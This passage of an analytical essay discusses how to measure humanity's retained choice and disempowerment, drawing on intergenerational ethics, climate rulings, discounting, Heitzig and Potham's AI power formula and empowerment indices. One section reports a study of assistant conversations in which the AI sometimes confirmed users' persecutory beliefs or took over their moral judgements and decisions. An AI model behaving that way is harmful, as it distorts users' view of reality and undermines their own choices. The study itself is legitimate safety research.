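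Spreading control as widely as possible would bring its own dangers. Suppose an experiment could start a deadly pandemic, and each laboratory able to run it has a 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe. With one laboratory, the chance that nobody runs it is 80%. With five deciding independently, the chance drops to 33%, and with twenty it is about 1%. When any one actor can cause an irreversible catastrophe, adding actors makes catastrophe more likely. Having more actors also makes monitoring harder, which is one reason Sienicki and Sienicki argue that neither concentrated nor widely spread capabilities are automatically safe.

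With the same numbers, spreading control helps when the danger is that nobody will act. If five laboratories each have an independent 20% chance of finding a cure, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67%, compared with 20% for a single laboratory.

Variety also protects against shared mistakes. If ten cities each have a 10% chance of misjudging a flood, and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten rely on the same AI model, they may all be wrong 10% of the time. The effective number of city governments is 10 in both cases.

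Some tasks need a body that can act for everyone. Rival states may each build dangerous weapons because they expect the others to, even if all of them would prefer that nobody did. No state can safely stop alone, so stopping takes an agreement and some means of enforcing it. Without an enforceable agreement, people may be unable to choose the future they all want, even if they share control perfectly equally.

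Such a body doesn't have to control everything else. Chin and colleagues give the example of the ozone layer, which scientists found was thinning because of chemicals called CFCs. Governments agreed to ban them, and the layer is gradually recovering. They did this without a world government, although it probably helped that a few companies made most of the chemicals. The agreement removed the option of producing CFCs and left countries free to make their other decisions separately.

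Sienicki and Sienicki argue that concentration of power alone doesn't establish permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts it also has to explain why the available ways of correcting abuses would fail. The Roman Republic, for example, could appoint a dictator to deal with an emergency, but normally for no more than six months. This limit lasted for centuries, until Sulla and Julius Caesar held the office without it, backed by armies loyal to them personally. AI systems that obeyed a single leader could make any time limit just as hard to enforce, unless somebody else could switch them off.

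## Options of future generations

Whoever controls humanity's options today, whether a few people or a whole electorate, also affects how many options remain for people born later. Those people can't vote on present decisions, strike against them or move to a country that decided differently. They may vastly outnumber everyone now alive, so a measure of retained choice can give very different results depending on how it counts them.

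Present choices also affect which people will be born. Derek Parfit pointed out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that none of us would exist if our parents had conceived at a very different time. A major policy changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so within a few generations it leads to an entirely different set of people. If a country drains its aquifers, its inhabitants in 2200 might have two outcomes each instead of four. None of them can complain of having lost two outcomes, because they would never have been born if the country had conserved the water.

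This is a problem for any measure that compares how people fare with how those same people would otherwise have fared, as Yang and colleagues' measure of bystander disempowerment does. Anonymity hides who lost what, but it is an advantage here because a score that ignores names can still rank four outcomes each above two. It doesn't help when the policies also lead to different numbers of people.

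### Jefferson's nineteen years

In a letter to James Madison dated 6 September 1789, Thomas Jefferson asked whether one generation has a right to bind another. He started from the principle that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living". A usufruct is a right to use property and keep what it yields without using up the property. Jefferson imagined one generation of French people borrowing a fortune from Genoa to spend on their own pleasure, with heavy interest falling due only after most of them had died. He thought their successors would owe nothing.

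Jefferson applied the same reasoning to laws. *Jefferson and Madison Letters* (Journal of the American Revolution, 2025) reproduces his claim that every constitution and every law "naturally expires at the end of 19 years", and that enforcing it longer is an act of force. The History News Network notes that he worked out this period from mortality statistics. He calculated that most adults alive on any given date would be dead about 19 years later, so the majority that had accepted the law would no longer exist.

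Jefferson thought that letting a new generation repeal the laws it dislikes was a poor substitute for having laws expire, because factions and private interests can obstruct repeal. If the two houses of a parliament must agree to pass or repeal a law, and they disagree, an ordinary law stays in force but one with an expiry date lapses.

Madison replied in February 1790. According to the Federalist Society's *The Earth Belongs to the Living*, he argued that improvements made by the dead, such as the Constitution, create a debt for the living who benefit from them. He also warned that property would lose value as the laws protecting it neared expiry. This is a strong objection for anyone counting options, because laws that bind people can also increase what they are able to do. Someone who wants to plant an orchard or found a university, for example, needs rules that will last.

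Another limitation of Jefferson's rule is that letting a law expire gives people back a choice only if the choice still exists. If one generation passes a law allowing loggers to fell an ancient forest, the next can't bring the forest back by letting the law expire.

### Conserving options

The legal scholar Edith Brown Weiss addressed this kind of loss in *In Fairness to Future Generations* (1989). The National Academies' *Sustaining Our Water Resources* (1993) lists her three principles as the conservation of options, quality and access. The first requires each generation to conserve the diversity of natural and cultural resources so that it doesn't unduly restrict later generations' options.

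The United Nations University's *Alternative approaches to intergenerational equity* uses a trust fund to explain how options differ from quality. The fund holds shares in two energy companies and a computer company. If the trustee replaces them with worse companies of the same kinds, the fund loses quality but stays diverse. If the trustee puts everything into one oil company, the fund may keep its value but lose its diversity, leaving the heirs with less to fall back on if the price of oil collapses.

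The principle of access requires each generation to give its own members equitable access to what it inherits and to conserve that access for later generations. Without this principle, a generation could inherit every forest and seed variety intact, but with all of them owned by one company.

These principles don't require anyone to predict what later people will want, and they allow change. Covering a field with solar panels rules out growing crops there for a time, but it may save scarcer fuels. Under the United Nations University text, each generation need only maintain diversity "on balance", but should be extremely cautious about dams or mines that would destroy something unique. This requires a lot of judgement, such as deciding how many new crop varieties make up for an extinct one. According to the text, nobody has yet developed the indices needed to balance such gains and losses.

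The argument for the principles is based on what a generation would want if it didn't know when it would live. It would want to inherit the earth in at least as good a condition as any earlier generation had. But this thought experiment assumes that the generation will exist, so we can't use it to determine how many people there should be.

### The German climate order

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, in its *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021*, made the protection of future freedom enforceable. Lawyers call the case Neubauer, after the complainant and activist Luisa Neubauer. The Federal Climate Change Act of 2019 required Germany to cut greenhouse gas emissions at least 55% below their 1990 level by 2030 and set annual limits until then. For later years, it only told the government to set further limits in 2025. Two environmental associations and 45 people, including German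 children and 15 residents of Bangladesh and Nepal, challenged the Act.

The court noted that carbon dioxide (CO2) stays in the atmosphere almost permanently, so any limit on warming also limits the total amount that people can still emit. The German constitution obliges the state to protect the climate, and parliament had adopted the Paris Agreement's goal of keeping warming well below 2°C, and preferably to 1.5°C. The state will eventually have to restrict nearly every activity that emits CO2, and the more emissions the Act allows before 2030, the harsher the later restrictions must be. The court concluded that the Act was already affecting people's future freedom, although nobody had yet felt the restrictions.

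The timing of emissions matters as well as the total. Banning fuel-burning vehicles takes away little freedom if people can already travel without burning fuel, but a lot if they have no alternative. Using up most of the emissions budget early leaves less time to develop alternatives.

The German Advisory Council on the Environment had estimated the budget by aiming for a 67% chance of keeping warming to 1.75°C and giving Germany 1.1% of the global total, based on its share of the world's population. The Act allowed about 7 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases until 2030, and CO2 made up about 88% of German emissions. From these figures we can roughly estimate what would be left.

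| Germany's CO2 budget | Billion tonnes |
|---|---|
| Total from 2020 onwards | 6.7 |
| Allowed from 2020 to 2030 | about 6.2 |
| Left for all later years | about 0.5 |

At the rate the Act allowed for 2030, the remainder would last about a year. Some complainants argued for a total of only about 3.5 billion tonnes, which Germany would have used up well before 2030.

These estimates are very uncertain. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose global figures the council used, put the uncertainty about how the climate responds to emissions at 400 billion tonnes in either direction. Germany's 1.1% share of that is 4.4 billion tonnes, about two thirds of its budget of 6.7 billion tonnes. The court therefore did not treat the budget as an exact limit, and it did not strike down the amounts allowed until 2030. But it held that parliament must take account of sufficiently reliable signs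 of irreversible harm, even without full scientific certainty.

The Act violated the complainants' rights because it lacked adequate plans for cutting emissions after 2030. The court's press release, *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021), explains that one generation must not use up much of the carbon budget while doing little of the work to cut emissions, if this would leave later generations with drastic cuts and a comprehensive loss of freedom. The court gave parliament until the end of 2022 to write better rules. Verfassungsblog's *Intertemporal Freedom in the Historic Climate Protection Ruling* (2023) describes the outcome as a right to a proportional distribution of freedom over time.

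Germany's Federal Constitutional Court treated the young complainants differently from people not yet born. The young complainants could sue over their own future freedom because they could expect to live under the later restrictions themselves. It did not matter that almost everyone else in Germany would face them too. For the unborn, the court recognised only an "objective duty" of protection, which the state owes but no individual can enforce as a personal right. The environmental associations, which called themselves advocates of nature, had no standing to sue either.

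In practice, the unborn benefit from any protection that young people win in court, as long as both groups need the same protection. A complainant who was 15 in 2021 might live until about 2090. But if nuclear waste buried today began to leak in 2300, nobody now alive could claim that the leak would restrict their own freedom.

Under the order, the right to freedom over time covered only people who would live under German emission restrictions. It therefore excluded the residents of Bangladesh and Nepal, although German emissions also warm other countries. The court left open whether Germany owed these residents protection from climate change, and it found no breach in any case.

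### How other courts have treated the unborn

In 1993, the Philippine Supreme Court let a group of children sue over logging on behalf of generations yet unborn. Most recent rulings have been more cautious. In April 2024, an association of older Swiss women won a climate case against Switzerland at the European Court of Human Rights. The judges acknowledged that future generations will probably bear a growing burden and have no part in today's decisions, but they said states' legal obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights extend to people currently alive.

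South Korea's Constitutional Court came close to the German approach in August 2024, when it faulted a climate law for setting no quantitative targets for 2031 to 2049. In July 2025, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights said that the right to a healthy climate protects a collective interest of present and future generations.

Later that month, the International Court of Justice gave its advisory opinion on states' climate obligations. The UN General Assembly had asked specifically about harm to present and future generations. The court said that states must have due regard for the interests of future generations when they make climate policy. It used fairness between generations to interpret rules that already bind states, but did not give future generations a separate claim.

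A formula for measuring humanity's retained choice has to give the interests of future generations an exact weight, whereas a court can require governments to have due regard for those generations without saying how much their interests count.

### Discounting

Economists usually give later benefits less weight. At a discount rate of 3% a year, an option available in t years counts for 1/1.03^t as much as the same option today.

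| Discount rate | Weight after 50 years | After 100 years | After 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.0000004 |
| 1% | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.007 |
| 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.61 |

Suppose a project would give ten people one extra bit of choice each today and take one bit from each of 100 people a century from now. At a 3% annual discount rate, the later loss counts as about 5 bits, less than the 10 gained, so the project goes ahead. At 1%, it counts as about 37 bits, so the project is rejected. At 3%, one person's loss today outweighs the same loss to more than two million people 500 years from now.

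One reason to discount money is that later people will probably be richer, so an extra pound will matter less to them. This doesn't carry over directly to options, because people may get richer while having fewer futures open to them. If later people have more options, measuring them in bits already gives each extra option less weight.

A better reason for discounting future options is that there may be nobody left to use them. If humanity has a 0.1% chance of dying out each year, it has a 61% chance of surviving 500 years, so we can weight options at that date by 0.61 without caring any less about the people who would have them. Any further discount is pure time preference, which gives people less weight simply because they live later. Frank Ramsey, who founded the theory of optimal saving in 1928, called this "ethically indefensible".

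### A future without an end

If we knew when the future would end, we could weight all generations equally and add up their options. But economists often model the future as endless, because any fixed end date would leave out everyone born after it. It then seems reasonable to require that swapping the options of two generations doesn't change the score, and that the score rises whenever one generation gains options and no other loses any.

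Neither a plain total nor a discounted total can both reflect every gain in options and treat generations equally. If infinitely many generations each have 2 bits of choice, the plain total is infinite, and it is still infinite if the first generation has 3 bits instead. A discounted total would increase, but it gives later generations less weight.

We could instead compare running totals, but this doesn't always rank one future above another. Suppose successive generations have 2, 0, 2, 0, 2 bits and so on forever in one future, and 1, 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on in another. The running totals are 2, 2, 4, 4, 6 in the first and 1, 3, 3, 5, 5 in the second, so the lead changes with every generation.

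Peter Diamond proved in 1965 that no complete ranking can meet both requirements if it must also be continuous, meaning that small changes in the options never cause abrupt changes in the ranking. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra (2003) dropped continuity and showed that no numerical score can meet both requirements, even if each generation simply has an option or lacks it.

Their proof constructs one future for every real number between 0 and 1. In the future for a larger number, every generation that has the option in the future for a smaller number still has it, and so do infinitely many others. Adding one more generation with the option to any of these futures must raise its score, which leaves a gap between its old and new scores. The gaps can't overlap, because even after the future for a smaller number gains a generation, the future for a larger number has infinitely many more generations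 with the option. Every gap contains at least one fraction. But there are more real numbers than fractions, so there can't be a separate fraction for every gap.

Lars-Gunnar Svensson showed in 1980 that complete rankings meeting both requirements exist if we don't require a numerical score. Later work showed that nobody can write one down explicitly, so they can't be used for measurement.

Graciela Chichilnisky (1996), in *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development*, accepted some unequal treatment but ruled out the extremes. The present is a dictator under a rule if, whenever one future ranks above another, nothing that happens after some date could reverse the ranking. Ordinary discounting has this flaw. The future is a dictator if nothing that happens before some date could reverse it, as when a rule looks only at the level that options eventually settle at. Chichilnisky's rule combines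 the two:

score = θ × discounted average + (1 − θ) × long-run level

The weight θ (theta) lies strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose each generation counts for a fifth less than the one before, and θ is ½. If the first ten generations have 10 bits each and all later generations have 0, the discounted average is 8.9, the long-run level is 0 and the score is about 4.5. If every generation has 5 bits, all three figures are 5. The second future therefore scores higher, although the discounted average alone would rank the first higher.

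The rule can also encourage endless delay. Say every generation has 6 bits until one of them restores a damaged forest. The generation that does the work has 0 bits, and all later generations have 7. With the same weights, the score is 6.3 if the first generation does the work, and it rises towards 6.5 the longer they wait. If nobody ever does it, the score is 6. Leaving the work to the next generation therefore always raises the score, so no plan is best.

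### Heitzig and Potham's time formula

Heitzig and Potham use discounting together with an aversion to inequality over time. Their population score P, which combines everyone's power at a single moment, goes into a score for a whole sequence of moments:

T = −log₂ (sum over present and future moments of γ^k × 2^(−η × P))

Here k is the number of steps from now. The discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how quickly later moments lose weight. The parameter η (eta), which is above 0, sets how strongly the formula favours an even spread of power over time. If the future is uncertain, a further formula combines the values of T for the possible futures, using another parameter, ρ (rho), to penalise uncertainty.

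One of the axioms behind T is impatience, under which moving power to an earlier moment raises the score. Heitzig and Potham have therefore built in the pure time preference that Ramsey rejected. In the 2025 experiment, they set the discount factor γ to 0.99, which halves the weight after 69 steps. A step could be a year or a minute, so we learn little from γ about future generations until someone specifies its length.

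Discounting also weakens the protection of a person's last choice. Suppose one person is alive now and another at the next step, each with 1 bit, and ξ and η are both 1. Without discounting, no gain to the first person could make up for the second losing their choice. With γ at 0.9, the sum starts at 0.95. If the second person loses their choice, they add 0.9 to the sum, but if the first person also rises to 5 bits, the total is about 0.93. This counts as an improvement because a lower sum is better.

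When η is 1, any discounting removes this guarantee for later people. Raising η to 2 restores it for a limited time. With γ at 0.99, it protects people up to 109 steps ahead.

The order of the calculation also matters. Heitzig and Potham aggregate across people at each moment, then across moments. If two people take turns having 2 bits and 0 bits, T is the same as if one always had 2 bits and the other always had 0, because the distribution at every moment is the same. T therefore doesn't distinguish taking turns from keeping the same minority persistently worse off.

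An appendix describes the reverse order, in which each person's lifetime power is calculated first. Over two moments, with no discounting, η at 1 and ξ at 2, taking turns gives a sum of about 3.1 and the fixed arrangement about 4.3. A lower sum is better, so taking turns ranks higher. Heitzig and Potham prefer their own order partly because it gives a figure for each moment, so generations can be compared. They suggest that an AI system could use this figure as a constraint, taking only actions that keep expected long-term power at least as high as if today's level continued. This is close to Weiss's condition that no generation should pass on less than it received.

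### How population size changes the score

The formulas for P and T give odd results when the number of people changes. With ξ at 1, adding an eleventh person with the same four outcomes to World A lowers P from −1.32 to −1.46, although nobody has lost anything.

| Change to World A | Total options | Total bits | Mean bits | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 20 | 2 | −1.32 |
| Add a person with 2 bits | 44 | 22 | 2 | −1.46 |
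| Add a person with 1 bit | 42 | 21 | 1.91 | −1.58 |
| Add a person with 0 bits | 41 | 20 | 1.82 | −1.81 |
| Remove a person | 36 | 18 | 2 | −1.17 |

Adding any real person lowers P. This follows from the disempowerment focus, the axiom that adding a person of unlimited power leaves P unchanged, because every real person has less than unlimited power. Halving a population raises P by 1, as much as doubling everyone's options does when ξ is 1. A world with one person who has no choice scores 0, higher than World A. With no people, the sum is 0 and P is infinite.

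A similar axiom applies to T. Adding a period at the end leaves the score unchanged only if everyone in that period has unlimited power, so any real extra period lowers the score. With γ at 0.9 and η at 1, World A scores −1.32 if it lasts one period and −4.64 if it lasts forever.

Heitzig and Potham's model has a fixed list of people and doesn't represent births or deaths, so it would be unfair to conclude that their AI would favour people's deaths. In a supplement to the 2025 version, they consider a person in a permanent coma, who can reach only one goal and so has 0 bits but still counts. If we treat death the same way, the formulas penalise death and extinction, as long as the dead stay on the list and the calculation continues after they die. Killing someone in World A raises the sum from 2.5 to 3.25 and lowers P to −1.70. If everybody dies after the first period and the calculation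 continues for ever with ten people at 0 bits, T is −6.53, worse than the −4.64 for World A lasting for ever.

Births are harder to handle because their effect on P depends on when the child joins the list. If the child joins at birth, P falls. If the child is already listed with 0 bits, being born with 2 bits raises P from −1.81 to −1.46. But a list of everyone who might ever be born would be enormous, and most of the people on it would never exist. A growing population could also violate the constraint that keeps long-term power from falling, even if each person had as many options as people have today. Both versions of the paper mention that they are likely to run into problems of population ethics, the study of how to compare populations of different sizes, but neither resolves them.

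Totals have the opposite problem. Total bits rise whenever we add someone with any choice, so 21 people with 1 bit each have a higher total than 10 people with 2 bits each. Parfit called the equivalent result for wellbeing the repugnant conclusion: a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose members flourish. Counting total options is worse still, because the total rises even when we add someone with no choice, who still has one option.

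We could adapt P to use an average by dividing the sum by the number of people before taking the logarithm. World A would then score 2 at any size, so adding people with the same options wouldn't raise its score. But the average rises when people with few options disappear. World B's score would go from 0.15 to 30 without the nine people who have no choice. Ten people with 2 bits each would also score no higher than one person with 2 bits, which is hard to accept if we think it matters that humanity has a future at all.

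Some economists instead choose a critical level, at which adding a person makes no difference to the score. Adding someone above that level raises the score, and adding someone below it lowers the score. Plain total bits have a critical level of 0 bits, and P has an infinite one. Setting the level at 1 bit would favour adding people who have more than two outcomes to choose from. This avoids both extremes, but it gives up the focus on disempowerment, and someone has to defend the chosen level.

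### Binding people in order to protect them

If later people might choose badly, a possibility the last section considered, people today could protect them by taking certain choices away. Suppose each generation can choose among four policies, one of which permanently leaves every later generation with a single outcome. Each generation that still has the choice has a 5% chance of adopting that policy. Without a ban on it, the first generation has 2 bits of choice, but the sixth has only a 77% chance of still having any choice, so it has 1.55 bits on average. With a ban, every generation has three policies, or 1.58 bits. The ban gives the first five generations slightly less choice and everyone after them more.

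The gain comes entirely from preventing an irreversible step. If later people could undo the fourth policy, banning it would reduce every generation's choice by about 0.4 bits and protect nobody. The example also assumes that we know which policy is dangerous. People who write permanent rules can be wrong about this or protecting themselves. The US Constitution prohibited any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of enslaved people. It still prohibits any amendment that would deprive a state of its equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent.

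Protections that are easy to remove have the opposite weakness. Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations in 2001 and didn't replace him when his term ended in 2006. Germany's constitution places human dignity and democracy beyond amendment, but two-thirds majorities in both chambers could repeal its climate article. After the Neubauer order, parliament adopted stricter targets of a 65% cut in emissions by 2030 and climate neutrality by 2045, but in 2024 it loosened the annual limits on individual sectors.

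Sweden delays constitutional changes instead of permanently banning them. Parliament must approve the same change twice, with a general election in between. If each parliament has a 5% chance of wrongly supporting an irreversible change, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that both support it is 0.25%. A lasting majority can still get its way, which would satisfy part of Jefferson's demand. But if both parliaments rely on the same bad advice, the second vote adds no protection.

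## How summary figures hide or show the disempowered

To protect people's options, now or in the future, somebody has to notice when people are losing them. Governments and international organisations usually track such changes through a single figure for each country or for the world. Critics have had decades to work out whose losses some of these figures leave out.

### Counting women at the top

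In 1995, the UN Development Programme introduced the Gender Empowerment Measure, which ranked countries by women's share in political and economic decisions. It gave equal weight to seats in the national parliament, senior and professional jobs, and earned income. Sweden and Norway had the highest scores of the 116 countries.

UNDP built a penalty for inequality into the formula. If women are half the population and hold a share s of the seats, the parliamentary component is 4 × s × (1 − s). It is 1 when women hold half the seats and 0.36 when they hold a tenth. Suppose a country has ten million women, and the number of women in its 300-seat parliament rises from 30 to 90. The component rises from 0.36 to 0.84 and the whole measure rises by 0.16, although only 60 more women hold seats. The penalty applies to the gap between women and men as groups, so inequality among women doesn't affect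 it.

Cueva Beteta objected in *What is missing in measures of Women's Empowerment?* (2006) that the measure captured inequality among the most educated and economically advantaged. The measure also left out women's power over decisions at home and over their own bodies and sexuality. A farmer's wife who needs her husband's permission to see a doctor could affect it only through the income figure, and unpaid work on the farm or in the house didn't count as income.

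Klasen (2006), in *UNDP's Gender-related Measures*, supported measures of this kind but found serious conceptual and empirical problems with this one. Klasen wanted to express every component as a ratio of women to men. UNDP had used the level of income as well as women's share of it, so a poor country couldn't score well even if its women and men were equal. UNDP later conceded this point in its *Frequently Asked Questions* on the measure's successor, and also acknowledged a "strong elite bias" in nearly all the indicators.

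Berik (2022) gives a reasonable defence of the measure in *Towards Improved Measures of Gender Inequality*, a history of UNDP's gender indices. At the time, nobody had usable data on economic power among less advantaged women, and figures on local councils or voter turnout covered too few countries. The measure drew attention to inequality in politics and at work, and encouraged other organisations to collect better data and build rival indices. Women in high office may also widen other people's options. Berik cites evidence that they are more likely than their male counterparts to support gender equality and push for spending on education, health and clean water.

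These were good reasons to publish the measure in 1995, but it doesn't describe most women's power. If women in parliament bring clean water to villages, we can measure that benefit directly by counting the villages that have it.

In 2010, UNDP replaced the measure with the Gender Inequality Index. It dropped income, kept seats in parliament, and added deaths in childbirth, teenage births, secondary schooling and participation in the labour force, which cover far more women than senior jobs do. But UNDP acknowledges that a country's score doesn't show which sex is worse off. Berik also reports Iñaki Permanyer's finding that the index had a correlation of −0.87 with national income per person, which shrank to −0.34 without childbirth deaths and teenage births. A bad score may therefore reflect a poor country's health service as much as its treatment of women.

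### The average country and the average person

The same data can give different results depending on what they are averaged over, as *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) shows. The report scores each country from 0 to 1 on liberal democracy, which combines free and fair elections with civil liberties, the rule of law, and courts and a legislature that can restrain the government. These scores don't count options, but they bear on an important one, people's ability to remove their rulers.

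| How countries are weighted | Peak | Fall since the peak | Level in 2025 | Back to the level of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 0.41 in 2012 | 10% | about 0.37 | 1995 |
| By population | 0.39 in 2003 | 30% | about 0.27 | 1978 |
| By size of economy | 0.60 in 2000 | over 36% | about 0.38 | lowest in over 50 years |

Weighting countries equally gives Timor-Leste as much influence as India, which has about a thousand times as many people. Recent declines in democracy have been severe in large countries. Four of the five most populous countries (India, China, Indonesia and Pakistan) are autocracies, and democracy is deteriorating rapidly in the fifth, the United States.

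The two averages can move in opposite directions. Suppose nine countries have one million people each, a tenth country has 91 million, and all ten score 0.50. The small countries then rise to 0.55 while the large one falls to 0.30. The average across countries rises to about 0.53, but the average across people falls to 0.32.

Nord and colleagues prefer to weight countries by population because democracy is rule by the people, and because they don't think advances in small countries compensate for declines in large ones. That seems right if we want to know how much democracy people have. But population weights can hide a small country's collapse. If Timor-Leste's score fell by 0.5, a rise of 0.0005 in India's would cancel it out in the average.

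Weighting countries by the size of their economies measures how much of the world's economic power lies in democracies. If we used it to measure retained choice, a person in a rich country would count many times more than a person in a poor one.

Even with population weights, everyone in a country gets the national score. The Black voters of Phillips County would have been counted as having as much democracy as the white voters who kept defeating them. More generally, Kovacevic (2010) points out in *Measurement of Inequality In Human Development* that country averages of income, literacy and life expectancy conceal widespread deprivation. An average may not describe the position of anyone in the country.

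### What a low rate in AI conversations means

Research on AI assistants has a similar problem, because conversations are the easiest thing to count. *Who's in Charge?*, a January 2026 paper by researchers at Anthropic, the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto, analysed 1.5 million conversations people had with Anthropic's assistant Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025.

In this study, disempowerment means that someone's beliefs are inaccurate, or that their judgements or actions don't fit their own values. This is narrower than a loss of options. A well-informed prisoner could count as empowered, and a millionaire who ends a marriage by sending an AI-written message, then regrets it the same evening, could count as disempowered without having lost any money.

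The researchers usually couldn't see what people valued or did afterwards, so they mainly rated each conversation's potential to disempower the user. A small AI model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest from none to severe on three risks: distorting the user's view of reality, taking over their moral judgements, and taking over decisions or actions that involve their values. In one severe pattern, the assistant confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them.

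Severe potential to distort reality was the most common of the three, occurring in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. About 1 in 300 conversations involved a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis.

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to disempower the user, compared with about 5% for healthcare and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development. Software made up about 40% of all conversations, so it lowered the overall rate.

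A change in what people use the assistant for can therefore look like a change in safety. Suppose 1,000 conversations include 400 about software, of which 2 are risky, and 600 about other things, of which 18 are risky. The overall rate is 2%. If programmers then double their use and nothing else changes, 22 of 1,400 conversations are risky. The rate has fallen to 1.6%, although the number of risky conversations has risen from 20 to 22.

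A rate as small as 0.076% still amounts to about 1,100 conversations in the sample. The researchers calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would have severe potential to distort reality. That would be almost 28 million a year.

Nobody can convert this into a number of people, because the researchers studied each conversation separately and didn't follow users between them. Over a year, it could mean 28 million people with one such conversation each, or the same 76,000 people every day. A brief on-screen warning might be enough in the first case, but people in the second would probably need help from another person. If the risk were the same in every conversation, someone who had 1,000 in a year would have a 53% chance of at least one severe case. But risky conversations were more common among vulnerable and dependent users, so some people probably have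 many and most have none.

Conversations also rarely show what happened next. In 0.048% of conversations, the researchers found signs that users had actually adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018%, signs that they had acted against their own values. They think these figures are probably too low. Someone who regrets following the assistant's advice may never tell it so, and most of the users who adopted false beliefs showed no regret. The effects on other people are even harder to trace. If an assistant tells a user that her boyfriend is a narcissist and she leaves him, he appears in the data only as someone she talked about.

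User satisfaction ratings wouldn't reveal the problem either. In a separate set of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average.

The rates are approximate. The larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so a moderate case could still be rated severe. Measured rates of rare events are also sensitive to small errors. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, two thirds of the reported figure. The differences between subjects are large enough to be more trustworthy than the exact overall rate.

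### Counting people below a line

Sabina Alkire and James Foster developed a method of measuring poverty by counting how many things each person lacks at once. *The Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index* (Alkire, Meinzen-Dick and colleagues, 2013) applied it to women in farming. The US government commissioned the index to track the effects of Feed the Future, its food security programme (Alkire, Malapit and colleagues, 2013, *Instructional Guide on the Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index*).

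Interviewers ask each woman about ten matters in five domains. Each domain has a weight of one fifth.

| Domain | Indicators | Weight of each indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Production | having a say in farming decisions; acting on her own reasons | 1/10 |
| Resources | owning assets; buying and selling them; decisions about credit | 1/15 |
| Income | control over how it is spent | 1/5 |
| Leadership | belonging to a group; speaking in public | 1/10 |
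| Time | workload; leisure | 1/10 |

Each indicator has its own cut-off. For example, a woman falls short on workload if she worked more than 10.5 hours in the previous day. Her inadequacy score is the total weight of the indicators in which she falls short. She counts as disempowered if that score is above 20%, and as empowered otherwise.

The disempowerment figure for a whole area is then

share of women who are disempowered × their average inadequacy score.

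In the pilot in southwestern Bangladesh, 61% of women were disempowered, and on average these women fell short in about 42% of the weighted indicators. Multiplying the two figures gives about 0.25, which the published index subtracts from 1 so that higher scores are better. The index also gives a tenth of its total weight to a comparison between women and the men in their own households, since a woman can match her husband when neither has much say over anything.

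Multiplying by depth matters because the share of disempowered women doesn't change when a woman already below the line sinks further. Suppose six of ten women are disempowered, each with an inadequacy score of 40%. Multiplying the 60% share by that score gives 0.24. If one of the six also loses control over her income, the share is still 60%, but the combined figure rises to 0.26.

The method also shows whether the same people fall short in every domain, which separate statistics can't. Suppose two villages each have 100 women, and in each village 20 women fall short in each of the five domains. In the first village the same 20 women fall short in all five, while in the second every woman falls short in exactly one. Separate charts of the five domains would be identical for the two villages, but the disempowerment figure is 0.2 for the first and 0 for the second.

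The 0 for the second village can mislead, because all 100 women there lack something important. None of it counts, because a woman with a score of exactly 20% is still classed as empowered. A woman with no control over how income is spent counts as empowered if she lacks nothing else that is measured. So does a woman who owns nothing, can't buy or sell assets and has no say over credit.

The line can also distort priorities. Suppose a woman has no control over income and no say over credit, which gives her an inadequacy score of 27%. If a project gives her a say over credit, she reaches the line and all 27 percentage points disappear from the total. Giving the same say to a woman with a score of 80% removes only 7 points. An official who wanted the index to improve quickly would therefore help women near the line first, even though the method is supposed to draw attention to the worst-off.

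### Where to draw the line

We can apply the same idea to options by calling anyone with less than 1 bit of individual power disempowered. Nobody in World A is disempowered, because all ten people have 2 bits. In World B, nine of the ten have 0 bits, so 90% are disempowered. The powerful person's billion outcomes don't reduce that share, although they were enough to rank World B higher on total bits.

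The line can also be higher than 1 bit. We can then measure depth as the fraction of the required bits that a person lacks.

| Line | World A: share below | World A: share × depth | World B: share below | World B: share × depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 0% | 0 | 90% | 0.90 |
| 3 bits | 100% | 0.33 | 90% | 0.90 |
| 25 bits | 100% | 0.92 | 90% | 0.90 |

With the line at 3 bits, World A looks worse by the share of people below it, because everyone there falls slightly short. A figure that combines this share with how far below the line people fall puts World A ahead again, and World A stays ahead until the line passes 20 bits, or about a million outcomes. So, at least in this example, the choice of line affects the combined figure much less than the simple share.

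Actual indices are sensitive in the same way. Nord and colleagues report that 74% of the world's people live in autocracies. But Indonesia and Mexico, which together have more than 400 million people, are so close to the line between autocracy and democracy that measurement error could have put them on the wrong side. Counting both as democracies would lower the figure to about 69%.

In 2025, the United States lost its classification as a liberal democracy. The share of people in Western Europe and North America who live in liberal democracies fell from 82% to 42% in one year, mostly because the change reclassified more than 340 million Americans at once. American democracy did decline sharply, and Nord and colleagues estimate that it is back at its 1965 level. But even a small decline would have changed the country's category if it had started just above the threshold.

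No fact about farming makes 80% the correct threshold for empowerment. *Development of the project-level Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index (pro-WEAI)* (Malapit, Quisumbing and colleagues, 2019) presents a later version of the index for assessing individual projects, with twelve equally weighted indicators and a threshold of 75%. Richardson's (2018) review of research on women's empowerment recommends methods that minimise implicit judgements and warns against some ways of classifying women as empowered.

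The weights are also open to dispute. Control over income counts three times as much as a say over credit, though a woman who wants to start a business might reverse that. *Hitting the target and missing the point?*, a critique of empowerment measures in agricultural development, argues that they are too simplified, that outsiders define what they measure, and that they handle the relevance of gender in different local settings badly. Asking women in each place what matters to them would help, but using different weights in each country would make countries harder to compare.

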